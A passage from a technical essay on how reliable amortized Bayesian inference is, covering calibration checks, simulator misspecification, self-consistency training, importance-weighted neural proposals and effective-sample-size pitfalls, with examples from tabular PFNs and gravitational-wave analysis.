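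In a PFN, the written prior only generates training data. One can read the program that draws the graphs, but checking a prediction against it is harder. Hülskamp and colleagues list several reasons why standard samplers can't compute the exact answer for current priors. Hidden nodes leave the likelihood without a closed form, and dividing a continuous quantity into classes makes the likelihood discontinuous. TabPFN's program also sets the class boundaries from the values in the finished table, so the rows aren't independent.

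The error of a deployed PFN can be split into three parts. The context error would remain even with exact Bayesian inference, because a finite table leaves the true process uncertain. The prior error arises when real tables come from processes that are rare or impossible under the prior. The amortization error is the difference between the network's output and the exact posterior predictive distribution, and it is the only part that pretraining controls.

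To measure the amortization error, Hülskamp and colleagues needed a prior for which a sampler could compute the answer. They kept a realistic generator for the columns but used a small random neural network to generate the labels, then trained PFNs from scratch on that prior. For each of 512 test tasks, they ran 24 Markov chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. The sampler's average predictions were slightly better than the PFN's, but the two were very close across tables of 4 to 4,096 rows.

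Most of the remaining error fell on a few inputs near the boundary between classes. With tables of 1,024 rows or more, the worst tenth of inputs accounted for over 80% of it. At 4,096 rows, the PFN's prediction was outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of the inputs. The chains also disagree most near the boundary, so the reference is least reliable where the PFN looks worst, but overall the PFN's error was several times larger than the sampler's. The researchers also stretched the features by a factor of 1.5, 2 or 3, which produces inputs that are rare in training but still have a well-defined correct answer. The gap grew with the stretch for all but the smallest tables.

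Current priors don't allow this comparison, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several copies of a network with different random seeds and different simulated tables, and counted how often two copies predicted different classes. Wherever the prior defines a correct answer, a disagreement means that at least one copy has departed from it. On 30 real datasets, disagreement fell quickly until about 10,000 training tables and then more slowly. In that slower phase, copies of TabICLv2 went from disagreeing on 9.1% of rows to 7.6%, and copies of a small reimplementation of TabPFN went from 6.7% to 3.7%. Growing TabICLv2 from 1.5 to 9 million parameters reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%, about one row in 17. Meanwhile, the part of the loss due to limited training data shrank 30- to 50-fold.

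Those are small networks, but the pattern held at full size. The average of eight TabICLv2 networks, each with 27.5 million parameters, predicted better than a typical member on all 51 benchmark datasets. On real data, some of the disagreement probably comes from tables unlike anything in the prior, where no exact answer exists. Comparing copies also can't reveal an error they all share. An engineer who knows the prior, the architecture and the training recipe still couldn't say which class a particular copy will choose for the rows where the copies disagree.

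### Overconfidence and simulation-based calibration

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested neural networks that estimate posteriors, likelihoods or likelihood ratios, along with older methods that keep only the simulations resembling the observation. Every method tested could produce overconfident posteriors. Averaging several networks made the results more reliable.

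They measured this with expected coverage, the share of simulated datasets for which the network's region at a given level, such as 95%, contains the true parameters. If the 95% regions contain them only 80% of the time, the regions are too narrow. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which has a chapter based on the journal version of that work, argues that perfect approximations are unattainable and that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic goal. Regions that are too wide waste information, while regions that are too narrow can lead a physicist to rule out the true theory.

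Simulation-based calibration is a finer version of the same check. For a single parameter, it goes like this:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Run the simulator on it to get an observation.
3. Draw 99 values from the network's posterior for that observation.
4. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than the true value. This rank is between 0 and 99.
5. Repeat with several hundred new true values and plot the ranks as a histogram.

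Given the observation, the true value is a draw from the exact posterior. If the network's posterior is also exact, the true value is one of 100 draws from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Ranks cluster at both ends when the network's posteriors are too narrow, and in the middle when they are too wide. The histogram also shows coverage, because a central 90% interval contains the true value when that value's rank is between 5 and 94.

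Each repetition of the calibration check requires a new run with a Markov chain sampler but only a fraction of a second with a trained network, so Kühmichel and colleagues treat the check as routine. They also warn that passing it doesn't prove that the posterior is correct, although failing it does prove miscalibration.

In an extreme case, the network for the faulty machine ignores the alarm and always returns a fault probability of 0.01. Exactly 1% of all simulated machines have a fault, so the network is perfectly calibrated. Yet after an alarm, the machine keeps running when it should stop. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* that the prior itself is perfectly calibrated, so calibration can't distinguish a good posterior from one that ignores the data.

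A better check is easy in this example because many runs share the same observation. Of 10,000 simulated runs, 585 have an alarm. The network gives each of these a fault probability of 0.01, which implies about six faults, but there are about 90. If each observation is an image or a long time series, no two are alike, so someone has to decide which ones count as similar.

A less extreme failure is harder to catch. Suppose a network is exact for 99% of simulated observations, but its 95% intervals always miss for the other 1%. Its overall coverage is 94.05%. A check with 500 simulated datasets would give about 470 hits instead of 475, roughly one standard error short, so the network would normally pass. Yet for a real observation in that 1%, its intervals would miss the true value. With 50,000 datasets the shortfall would be nearly ten standard errors, and an engineer would know something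 was wrong, but not whether it affected the observation at hand.

In the PFN experiments, a network passed a calibration check on average even though its predictions often fell outside the range of all 24 chains. When Hülskamp and colleagues compared its predicted probabilities with the true ones, the calibration slope was within 0.03 of its ideal value for all but the smallest tables.

Networks that partly ignore the data also occur in practice. Olischläger and colleagues trace this to the link between the summary network and the network that turns summaries into a posterior. If the summary carries no information about some parameter early in training, the second network learns to ignore the summary for that parameter and return the prior. Almost no training signal then reaches the summary network, and both networks can stay stuck for thousands of steps.

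The diagnostic finds the direction in parameter space that the summaries preserve worst, and measures how well the summaries can reconstruct it on a scale from 0 to 1. In a model of gravitational lenses with 17 parameters, summaries from ordinary training scored 0.61 or 0.73, depending on the type of network. Adding a loss that forced the summaries to directly predict the parameters raised the score to at least 0.87. The added loss helped in three of four scientific applications, but made no consistent difference in the fourth, a model of how mice exchange gut microbes. The diagnostic works best with reference posteriors from a slower method, but users of these networks often don't have those posteriors.

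### When the simulator is wrong

All of these calibration checks use simulated data. If the simulator omits something important, real data can fall where the network had no training examples. A mismatch between the model and the process that produced the data is called misspecification.

A misspecified model affects samplers and networks differently. Suppose *x* has a standard normal prior, the measurement *y* adds standard normal noise, and the measured value is 10. Under the model, that is about seven standard deviations from the expected value, so the model is almost certainly wrong. Bayes' rule still gives a definite posterior, a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 0.5, and a Markov chain sampler that has converged will return it. This posterior may describe reality badly, but a person who has read the model can work out where it came from and which assumption is at fault. Kühmichel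 and colleagues contrast this with a trained network, whose output may no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian update for the model. The network's answer then depends on the training data and on how the architecture extrapolates, so a person can't explain it by reading the model.

*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 investigation by Cannon, Ward and Schmon as early work on this problem, which found that the extrapolated posteriors are often overconfident or misleading. Even with exact inference, Bayesian intervals generally lose their coverage when the model is wrong, and the network adds its own error.

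That error can also go the other way. In one experiment, Kelly and colleagues simulated six linked time series with a noise scale of 0.1 and added a constant drift that the model didn't allow for. The prior for the noise scale was uniform between 0 and 1. Over 100 repetitions, the 95% intervals from ordinary neural posterior estimation always contained the true value, but the average error was 0.40 and the root-mean-square error was 0.49. The prior itself would give the same figures, so the network had apparently learned almost nothing about the noise.

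Comparing the real data with the simulations can reveal problems. BayesFlow compares their learned summaries and flags an observation whose summaries would be unusual for simulated data. Unlike calibration, this check tests the specific observation being analyzed. It can miss a mismatch if the summary network discards the relevant information, and the posterior for a flagged observation may still be accurate.

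### Training on real observations

Real data have no labels, because nobody knows the true parameters. Self-consistency training gets around this by rearranging Bayes' rule:

$$p(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(x \mid y)}$$

The left side doesn't contain *x*, so with the exact posterior the right side has the same value for every *x*. With a network's inexact *q*(*x* | *y*) in the denominator, the value varies with *x*, which reveals the error. In the machine example, after an alarm, the exact posterior gives 0.009/0.154 for a fault and 0.0495/0.846 for no fault, both about 0.0585. The network that outputs 0.05 gives 0.18 for a fault and 0.052 for no fault. Because these values differ, we can tell that the network is wrong without knowing whether the machine has a fault.

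Mishra and colleagues turn this into a training loss, the variance of the log ratio across values of *x*, and add it to the usual loss on simulations. They prove that if the likelihood is known, the combined loss has its minimum at the exact posterior of the written model, whatever real data one uses. So in principle there is no trade-off between robustness and fidelity to the model.

In the test with ten unknown means, adding 32 unlabeled observations centered on 3 made the network's posteriors nearly perfect, even for measurements well beyond both training sets. As few as four brought a clear improvement. With 100 unknown means the gains were still large, but the posteriors were no longer close to perfect.

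They also modeled yearly air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States, with 1,024 simulations for training and real data from eight of the countries. The ordinary network was highly inaccurate for many countries. With self-consistency, the estimates of how strongly one year's change depends on the previous year's closely matched Stan's Markov chain Monte Carlo estimates for all but one country. In a model of a neuron's voltage, self-consistency reduced the bias of the predictions on almost all of 1,000 simulated datasets from outside the training range.

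The guarantee requires a constant ratio wherever the exact posterior has probability, but the experiments computed the variance only over values drawn from the network's current posterior. The worst network in the earlier table, which gives a fault zero probability after an alarm, would therefore pass. Every value drawn from it is "no fault", so the ratio is always 0.0495 and the variance is zero. A network that covers only one of two separate peaks in the exact posterior can also pass. The ordinary loss on simulations penalizes such omissions, but only where there are simulations.

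Many simulators have no usable likelihood, so a second network has to learn it. The self-consistency loss then measures whether the two networks are consistent with each other, and they can be consistent and still wrong. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a posterior network that returns the prior and a likelihood network that returns the same value for all parameters. In their tests, self-consistency still helped with a learned likelihood, but less than with a known one.

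Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, found a sharper difference when they used *p*(*y*) to compare models. Misspecification is almost unavoidable in model comparison because at least some of the candidates are usually wrong. With a known likelihood and unlabeled data shifted by 5 units from the model's predictions, their network estimated *p*(*y*) almost perfectly at that shift and with a small error at a shift of 8. Without a known likelihood, the benefit was inconsistent. Networks trained to directly output the model probabilities failed under misspecification, with or without the extra loss.

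Self-consistency training can also undo earlier gains. In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) updated a regression network on one dataset after another. After the last update, its posteriors for earlier datasets were worse than if it had trained only on simulations. Mixing a small stored sample of each earlier dataset into later training largely prevented this. Another experiment, with response times from eight similar psychology studies, showed no noticeable forgetting. The prior and likelihood stayed the same throughout, so comparing versions of the written model would not have explained why the posteriors changed.

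### Changing the target

Self-consistency brings the network back to the posterior of the model as written. Scientists don't always want that posterior, because when the model is wrong, its exact posterior can be precise and misleading. Robust estimators explicitly model how the data may differ from the simulations, so they estimate a different posterior.

Kelly and colleagues divide the network's error at a given observation into estimation error, which comes from having too few useful training examples nearby, and extrapolation error, which comes from data that the simulator can't produce. They treat each separately.

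Preconditioning reweights the simulations so that training concentrates on those resembling the real observation. This doesn't distort the posterior, because the weights depend only on the data and not on the parameters. For example, discarding half of the machine runs without an alarm leaves the share of faults among the runs with an alarm at 90/585. Preconditioning helps most when a vague prior produces unrealistic simulations. In one neuron model, 99.98% of the draws from the prior had undefined features.

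For the second, they use an earlier method called robust neural posterior estimation. It assumes that each summary of the data usually has a tiny error but occasionally a large one. It draws cleaned-up summaries that are close to the observed ones and that the simulator could have produced, then passes them to the network.

Their clearest test uses 200 numbers that the model assumes come from a Weibull distribution, which allows only positive values. In the real process, about 5% of the numbers come from a bell curve centered on −1. The summaries are the mean, the variance and the minimum. Each method had 20,000 simulations, and the results are averages over 100 repetitions:

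| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural posterior estimation | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Robust step only | 0.30 | 5.29 |
| Preconditioning only | 0.17 to 0.19 | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| Both | 0.85 to 0.98 | 0.07 to 0.09 |

The ranges cover two weighting schemes. Neither step is enough alone, and the robust step by itself made the average error much worse. On growth data from four mouse tumors, the two steps together, with one of the weighting schemes, matched or beat every other method.

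In the Weibull test, the written model has no posterior, because a negative minimum has probability zero for every parameter value and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The ordinary network still returned a distribution. To score the methods, Kelly and colleagues had to choose a right answer, and they used the parameter value, about 0.789, that best matches the mean and variance while ignoring the minimum. That choice is reasonable if the negative values are instrument errors. If they are real, the Weibull model needs to change, and good coverage of 0.789 is irrelevant.

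Anyone examining a robust system therefore has to read the error model as well as the simulator, because together they define the posterior the network is trained to approximate. Preconditioning trains the network for a single observation, so each new dataset requires new training and the main advantage of amortization is lost.

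## Learned proposals corrected by importance weights

If a program can compute the likelihood of the written model, its users don't have to trust a network's posterior. The network proposes values for the latent variables, and the program scores each proposal under the model to determine how much it counts toward the answer. This is the strongest argument that a readable model can contain an unreadable network. As the number of draws grows, the answer converges to the written model's posterior despite the network's errors, as long as the network gives some probability to everything the posterior allows. A real system can take only a finite number of draws, so its answer is still approximate.

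### Scoring the proposals

The network's output *q*(*x* | *y*) now serves as a proposal distribution. The system draws *n* values from it and gives each one an importance weight:

$$w_i = \frac{p(y \mid x_i)\,p(x_i)}{q(x_i \mid y)}$$

The top of the fraction is the numerator of Bayes' rule, which comes straight from the written model. Dividing by *q* cancels the network's preferences, so a value that the network proposes twice as often counts half as much each time. The posterior average of any quantity *f* is then approximately

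$$\hat{f} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Statisticians call this estimator self-normalized because it divides by the total weight, which removes the need to know *p*(*y*). For the probability of a fault, *f* is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise.

Importance weighting would have corrected the machine whose network learned from an outdated prior. After an alarm, that network gives a fault a probability of 0.05, so 1,000 draws contain about 50 faults. Each fault has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.18, and each of the other 950 draws has a weight of 0.05 × 0.99/0.95 = 0.0521. The faults account for 9 of the total weight of 58.5, so the estimated probability of a fault is 0.154, and the machine stops. The weights use the current program text, so the correction works even if nobody remembers which prior the network learned from. An inspector who had read only the model and the stopping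 rule would have predicted the outcome correctly.

The usual measure of how well this has worked is the effective sample size (ESS), the number of equally weighted draws that the weighted draws are worth:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals *n* when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. The 1,000 draws above have an ESS of 815. Dividing the ESS by *n* gives the sample efficiency, here 81.5%.

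The proposal's support, the region to which it gives non-zero probability, must include the posterior's. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) gives this as the condition for its weighted estimates to converge. If a network gives a fault zero probability, it never proposes that fault, and the fault's estimated probability stays at 0 however many draws the system makes.

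The average weight is also useful, because it estimates *p*(*y*). In the example it is 58.5/1,000 = 0.0585, the exact probability of an alarm. On average, the logarithm of this estimate is too low, which gives a family of lower bounds for training:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\right] \le \log p(y)$$

This importance-weighted bound equals the ELBO with one draw and tightens as *K* grows. For the machine, it is −2.8925 with one draw and −2.8753 with two, against a true value of −2.8387. The importance-weighted autoencoder, a variant of the VAE, maximizes this bound, which reduces the pressure on the model's posteriors to be simple enough for the encoder to approximate. Anyone who later uses the encoder without the weights loses this benefit.

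### Inference compilation

Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, automated this for probabilistic programs. They call it compilation because it turns a program into a trained network. To make training data, the system replaces every `observe` statement with a `sample` statement, so the program generates observations instead of conditioning on them. The training loss is the same forward divergence as in neural posterior estimation. The system uses each simulated run only once, so the network can't overfit a fixed training set.

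A general program has no fixed list of latent variables, because a loop may repeat three times in one run and five in the next. Le and colleagues therefore give each `sample` statement an address and count how often a run has reached it. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, runs alongside the program. At each `sample` statement it takes the observation, the previous value and the current address, and outputs a proposal for the next value. When a training run reaches a new address, the system adds layers for it.

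The weight of a complete run is

$$w = \prod_n g_n(y_n \mid x)\;\prod_t \frac{f_t(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{q_t(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, y)}$$

where *f* stands for the distributions in the program's `sample` statements, *g* for those in its `observe` statements and *q* for the network's proposals. Computing this requires only the random choices made in that run, not a sum over every other run that could have produced the same data. The method can therefore handle some simulators whose overall likelihood is intractable, if engineers can intercept each random draw inside them. Harvey, Baydin and Wood (2019), in *Attention for Inference Compilation*, mention particle physics simulators as a successful use.

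Le and colleagues tested the method on seven styles of Captcha. After about 16 million training runs, it read between 91.0% and 99.9% of the images that their own programs had generated, taking less than a tenth of a second for each. On 500 real images each from Wikipedia and Facebook, the rate fell below 10%. Retuning the priors for font size and image noise several times raised it to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook. Importance weights can't correct this kind of failure, because they score every proposal against the same inaccurate program. Le and colleagues conclude that an overly broad model is better than a narrow one that is wrong.

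### Fifty draws without a fault

Suppose the machine's network is worse than before and gives a fault a probability of 0.02 after an alarm. There is time for 50 draws. A fault now has a weight of 0.45 and any other draw 0.0505, and both weights are exactly right. The answer depends on how many faults happen to be among the 50:

| Faults drawn | How often this happens | Estimated probability of a fault | ESS | What the machine does |
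|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 50 | keeps running |
| 1 | 37% | 0.154 | 26 | stops |
| 2 | 19% | 0.271 | 21 | stops |
| 3 | 6% | 0.363 | 19 | stops |

After 36% of alarms, the sample contains no faults, so the estimate is 0 and the ESS is at its maximum of 50 because all the weights are equal. When the sample contains one fault, the estimate is exactly right and the ESS drops to 26. An engineer who used the ESS to decide which results to trust would therefore accept the wrong estimate and question the right one. The machine could also respond differently to two identical alarms, and nobody could predict this from the model and the stopping rule.

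Increasing the number of draws to 228 brings the chance of missing the fault below 1% here. Larger problems can require far more draws than it is feasible to run.

### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, related the required number of draws to the forward KL divergence from the target, here the exact posterior, to the proposal. If the divergence is *L* nats, then under a condition on the weights, roughly e<sup>*L*</sup> draws are necessary and sufficient. That is about 22,000 draws for 10 nats and 485 million for 20. The divergence adds up over a program's random choices, so a hundred choices that contribute an average of 0.1 nats each give a total of 10 nats.

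The number is exponential because values typical of the posterior are rare among the network's draws. If every weight is divided by *p*(*y*), the average weight over those draws is 1, while a typical value from the posterior has a weight of about e<sup>*L*</sup>. Weights that large can therefore occur at most once in e<sup>*L*</sup> draws on average, so a much smaller sample will probably contain none. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the self-normalized estimator can then be completely wrong. For example, if *L* is 10 and there are 403 draws, there is at least an 86% chance that every draw has a log weight of 8 or less. The estimator then gives the region where the log weight is 8 or less a probability of 1, even if its true probability is close to zero.

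The condition is that log weights cluster around *L* for values drawn from the posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which they don't. The proposal is uniform over a million values, while the target gives just over half its probability to one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The divergence is 6.2 nats, which suggests that about 500 draws are enough. But 1,000 draws would miss the high-probability value 99.9% of the time, and their weights would then all be equal. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition. The number of draws must be large compared with the normalized weight of almost any value drawn from the target. In this example, a value drawn from the target has a weight of about 500,000 half the time, so reliable estimates take millions of draws from the proposal.

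The machine example has the same problem. To estimate the probability of a particular event, both papers use the target restricted to that event. The proposal gives the fault a probability of 0.02, so the threshold is 1/0.02 = 50 draws, the number the machine used. Beh and colleagues show that at such a threshold the chance of drawing no example of the event is close to 1/e, or 37%. Yet the proposal's overall divergence from the posterior is only 0.19 nats, which would suggest that one or two draws are enough. A small overall divergence therefore does little to ensure that the draws include an unlikely but important hypothesis.

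The ESS measures something slightly different, because it depends on squared weights and so is sensitive to a few very large ones. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the squared weights can have an infinite average even when the KL divergence is finite. Chatterjee and Diaconis compare the two criteria on 100 coin tosses, with a fair coin as the proposal and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time as the target. The KL divergence gives a sample size of about 3,700 draws, while a criterion based on the variance of the weights gives 2.8 million. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that a sample size on the scale of the variance-based one can be necessary when estimates must be accurate for a broad enough class of quantities.

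In practice nobody knows the divergence in advance, so users estimate the error from the draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a common test, which stops sampling when the estimated variance is small, will probably pass by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance. They call this absurd, since some problems need arbitrarily many draws. They suspected that self-normalized diagnostics might have the same defect, but had no proof.

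### High ESS with most of the target missing

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, gives an example in which the target has eight separate peaks in 16 dimensions. A sampler that reproduced one peak exactly and ignored the other seven had a sample efficiency between 0.98 and 1.00, though it missed 87% of the target's probability. Trained normalizing flows that reached two of the peaks had efficiencies between 0.91 and 0.97 and missed 78% to 87%. Xu proves a lower bound on the efficiency that depends only on how well the sampler fits the region it reaches, not on how much of the target lies outside that region. A sampler that fits a fragment of the target very well therefore gets a higher efficiency than a poor one that scatters its draws.

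Xu's flows learned from the reverse divergence, whereas inference compilation and neural posterior estimation use the forward divergence, which heavily penalizes missed peaks. In *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026) explain why this protection is incomplete. Training estimates the divergence from samples, so a peak with no samples adds nothing to the loss. They call the resulting high effective sample size a "fake ESS".

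Feng and colleagues study molecules and similar systems, where samples of the target are hard to get. Posterior networks are in less danger of missing peaks, because a simulator can supply unlimited samples. But for an unusual observation, the training data may contain only a few similar cases, and these could all come from the same peak. To find other peaks, Feng and colleagues add noise to draws, move each one uphill to the nearest peak and let it wander briefly nearby. In two tests, training with these points added to the loss recovered every peak, while training with the forward divergence alone missed some.

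Using several proposals doesn't necessarily help. In *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, Mousavi and Elvira (2026) placed five proposals on a target with five peaks. The sample efficiency was 0.79 with one proposal on each peak and only slightly lower, 0.73, with all five on the same peak. Their diagnostic, which counts distinct proposals, gave 5.0 and 1.0 respectively. For six proposals in two groups, it gave 2.0, which is the correct number of groups but doesn't show how many peaks the target has.

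The average weight can reveal a failure that the ESS does not detect. Xu shows that if a sampler never reaches part of the posterior, the average weight converges to *p*(*y*) multiplied by the share it does reach. For the network that never proposes a fault, the average is 0.0495. Dividing by the true *p*(*y*) of 0.0585 gives 0.846, so the sampler misses 15.4% of the posterior, which equals the posterior probability of a fault. This check requires an independent estimate of *p*(*y*), and in Xu's experiments a good estimate took between 70% and 282% as much computation as training the sampler.

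This comparison has the opposite weakness, because it can miss wrong proportions between peaks. One of Xu's samplers reached all 32 peaks of a target but put 64% of the probability in the wrong places. Comparing normalizing constants, which correspond to *p*(*y*) here, showed nothing missing, while the sample efficiency fell to 0.14. This weakness matters less for a system that reweights its draws, because reweighting corrects the proportions.

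The effects of reweighting therefore depend on the kind of error:

| Error | Reweighted answer | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proportions between regions that the draws reach | corrected, given enough draws | falls |
| Network's posterior too wide | corrected, given enough draws | falls |
| Posterior region with no draws in it | still wrong | can be perfect |
| Mistake in the written model | mistake remains | can be high or low |

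Xu also proposes a check that needs less computation. It searches for peaks from many random starting points, estimates how much probability each one holds from its height and curvature, and compares this with the share of the network's draws that fall nearby. With 2.7% of the computation used for training, its estimates of the missing probability were off by an average of 0.001 to 0.018 on three test targets. A built-in reliability test passed 16 of 60 runs, and 15 of those had an error below 0.01. The computation grows with dimension, and Xu estimates that the check would take as long as training at about 700 dimensions.

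No such check can prove that nothing is missing. Xu shows that for any finite set of points at which a method evaluates the target, one can add another peak so far away that the recorded values stay the same to any given precision. The new peak can still hold nearly all the probability. The proof assumes that the method can only evaluate the target, but we can also read a written model. Someone who reads that a program observes *x*² can see that −2 and +2 explain 4 equally well, without evaluating either. If a model has a short list of hypotheses, as the faulty machine does, one can score them all.

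### Gravitational waves

Astronomers use reweighting to analyze gravitational waves from merging black holes. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) applies it to DINGO, a network that infers the black holes' masses, spins, position and other parameters. The team analyzed 42 events with 100,000 draws each. The median sample efficiency was 10.9% with one model of the waves and 4.4% with a slower one. With the slower model, each event took about 10 hours on 64 processor cores, and the team estimates that a standard sampler would need several months.

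Dax and colleagues compared the results for two events with those of a conventional sampler. On the harder event, reweighting reduced the largest discrepancy in any single parameter from 0.053 to 0.002 nats. DINGO also estimated the wave's phase poorly and often returned the prior for it, as some of the networks in the previous section did. They therefore removed the phase from the network and computed it from the written likelihood on a grid of 5,001 values.

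Low efficiency also revealed inputs that the network couldn't handle. The efficiency was about 0.001% on a stretch of data with a burst of detector noise and no signal. In another test, the researchers started with random noise and altered it until the network returned almost the same posterior as for a real event. Nothing in the network's output would have made an observer suspicious, but the efficiency was 1.48% for the real data and 0.006% for the fake.

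Dax and colleagues argue that forward training ensures that secondary peaks are not missed, but they acknowledge in their supplement that DINGO occasionally gives too little probability to part of the posterior. A small sample may then contain no draws from that part, which makes both the estimate of *p*(*y*) and its estimated error too low. They recommend checking whether the estimate of *p*(*y*) stabilizes as the number of draws grows. For one event with a detector glitch, the efficiency kept falling toward zero as draws with very large weights appeared.

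They also made the comparison that Xu recommends for detecting lost regions. For both test events, the conventional estimate of *p*(*y*) was about one standard deviation higher than the reweighted one, as one would expect if DINGO had missed a region. For one event, they trained a new proposal on a million draws from the conventional sampler, and the logarithm of its estimate was within 0.01 of DINGO's. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully rule out a bias, since the two tests are not independent.

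Later systems are faster but still fail on some events. According to *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025), a newer version of DINGO produces 100,000 weighted draws in five to ten minutes instead of about an hour. In *BilbyFlow* (2026), Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues analyzed 38 events with a different network and reached a median efficiency of 7%. Reliable results took three to 90 minutes for the 29 events with efficiency above 1%, and up to 35 hours for the others. The network can make thousands of proposals in under a second, so nearly all of that time goes into correcting them. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026) used reweighted DINGO for most events and a conventional sampler for some of the rest.

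Louder signals make the problem harder because they give sharper posteriors. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) tested DINGO on simulated data from LISA, a planned space-based detector. The efficiency was 50% for a signal 87 times as strong as the noise, 12% at 500 times and 0.05% at 1,000 times. In the last case, 20,000 draws had an effective sample size of only 10. The network's posterior was too wide, as expected from forward training, so most proposals landed where the true posterior is close to zero. Longer training didn't help much.

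These results support combining forward training with reweighting. Most of the errors were visible because the network proposed too much rather than too little, which lowered the ESS. The results don't show how often a network misses a region altogether, because for most events nobody ran an independent check that would have found the missing region.

### Reducing the risk of missed regions

Pareto smoothing gets more information from the weights by fitting a standard heavy-tailed distribution to the largest of them. Steadier values from the fitted curve replace the most extreme weights, and the curve's shape indicates whether more draws are likely to produce much larger weights. A common rule treats a shape parameter above 0.7 as a warning. This can reveal a problem before a draw with an extremely large weight appears, but only if the existing weights already form a tail, which fifty equal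 weights, for example, do not.

A defensive mixture changes the proposal instead, taking most draws from the network and the rest from a broader distribution. The weights are computed from the combined probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a version by the statistician Tim Hesterberg in which one component concentrates on the values that matter most for the quantity of interest. In the machine example, suppose 10% of draws are always faults and the network makes the other 90%. The probability of proposing a fault rises from 0.02 to 0.118, and the chance that 50 draws contain no faults falls from 36% to 0.2%. The answer still converges to 0.154 because each fault now has a smaller weight.

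To add that component, someone has to know which hazard to look for. A readable model makes this easier, but it is still much harder when there are many possible hazards. For the machine with forty parts that may each have failed, if 10% of draws came from a component that chose evenly among all the combinations, any particular combination would be proposed about once in 11 trillion draws. The support condition would hold, but in practice the network would still determine which combinations were scored.

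The network's draws can also serve as proposals in a Markov chain. Blechschmidt, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems*, accept or reject each proposal according to the ratio of its weight to that of the current value. In the long run this gives exact samples from the posterior, but the chain can't reach a region until the network proposes a value there. In the machine example, the chain accepts the first fault the network proposes, but the chance of waiting more than 50 steps for one is again 36%. Blechschmidt and colleagues also found that the network was less accurate for sharply concentrated posteriors and unusual observations, where a good proposal matters most.

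Software can rule out some mistakes before sampling begins. *Learning Proposals for Probabilistic Programs with Inference Combinators* (Stites, Zimmermann et al., 2021) presents building blocks for samplers with neural proposals, designed so that valid pieces combine into a valid sampler. This prevents errors in tracking the importance weights, but each proposal must still cover its target distribution.

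Programming-language researchers have developed type systems and static analyses that can prove this support condition for some probabilistic programs. They work out which random choices the model can make and what range of values each can take, then check that the proposal allows all of them. This check would reject a proposal limited to values between 0 and 1 for a quantity that can be any real number, or a proposal program that skips a choice the model sometimes makes. Unlike testing, it covers every possible observation. But a network that chooses among options usually has a final layer that gives each one a positive probability, apart from rounding, so it would pass the check even if it proposed a fault only once in a billion draws.

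All of these methods need the exact score from the written model. If a surrogate supplies the likelihood instead, the weights correct the draws toward the surrogate's posterior, so even a perfect ESS is no evidence that the surrogate is right.

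## Neural likelihoods and emulators in place of simulators

Computing importance weights requires a likelihood, but for many scientific simulators no program can compute it, so researchers train a surrogate to supply it. The simulator's equations remain as readable as they were, but the posterior now depends on the surrogate, whose errors can grow with every observation.

### Data without probabilities

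Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to describe quick decisions between two options. Evidence starts between two boundaries and moves at each step by a constant drift plus random noise. The first boundary it reaches determines the choice, and the time it takes to get there, plus a fixed delay for seeing and moving, is the reaction time. A few lines of code can simulate this, but the probability of choosing "left" after 0.6 seconds is a total over every noisy path that first reaches the left boundary at that moment. If the simulator draws one random number per millisecond, that total is an integral over several hundred dimensions.

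The simplest version of the model has a likelihood formula that a computer can evaluate quickly. Fengler, Govindarajan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Likelihood approximation networks (LANs) for fast inference of simulation models* that a small change, such as letting the boundaries move closer together over time, can leave the model without such a formula. An older approach runs 10,000 to 100,000 simulations to estimate each likelihood value, then discards them. A Markov chain may need tens of thousands of these values, so fitting one model can take weeks.

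### Learning the likelihood

Neural likelihood estimation trains on the same kind of simulated pairs as neural posterior estimation, but in the other direction. The network takes parameters *x* and returns a distribution *q*(*y* | *x*) over data, and training raises the log-probability of the data that the simulator produced. For a real observation, the network's output takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

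$$\hat{p}(x \mid y) \propto q(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

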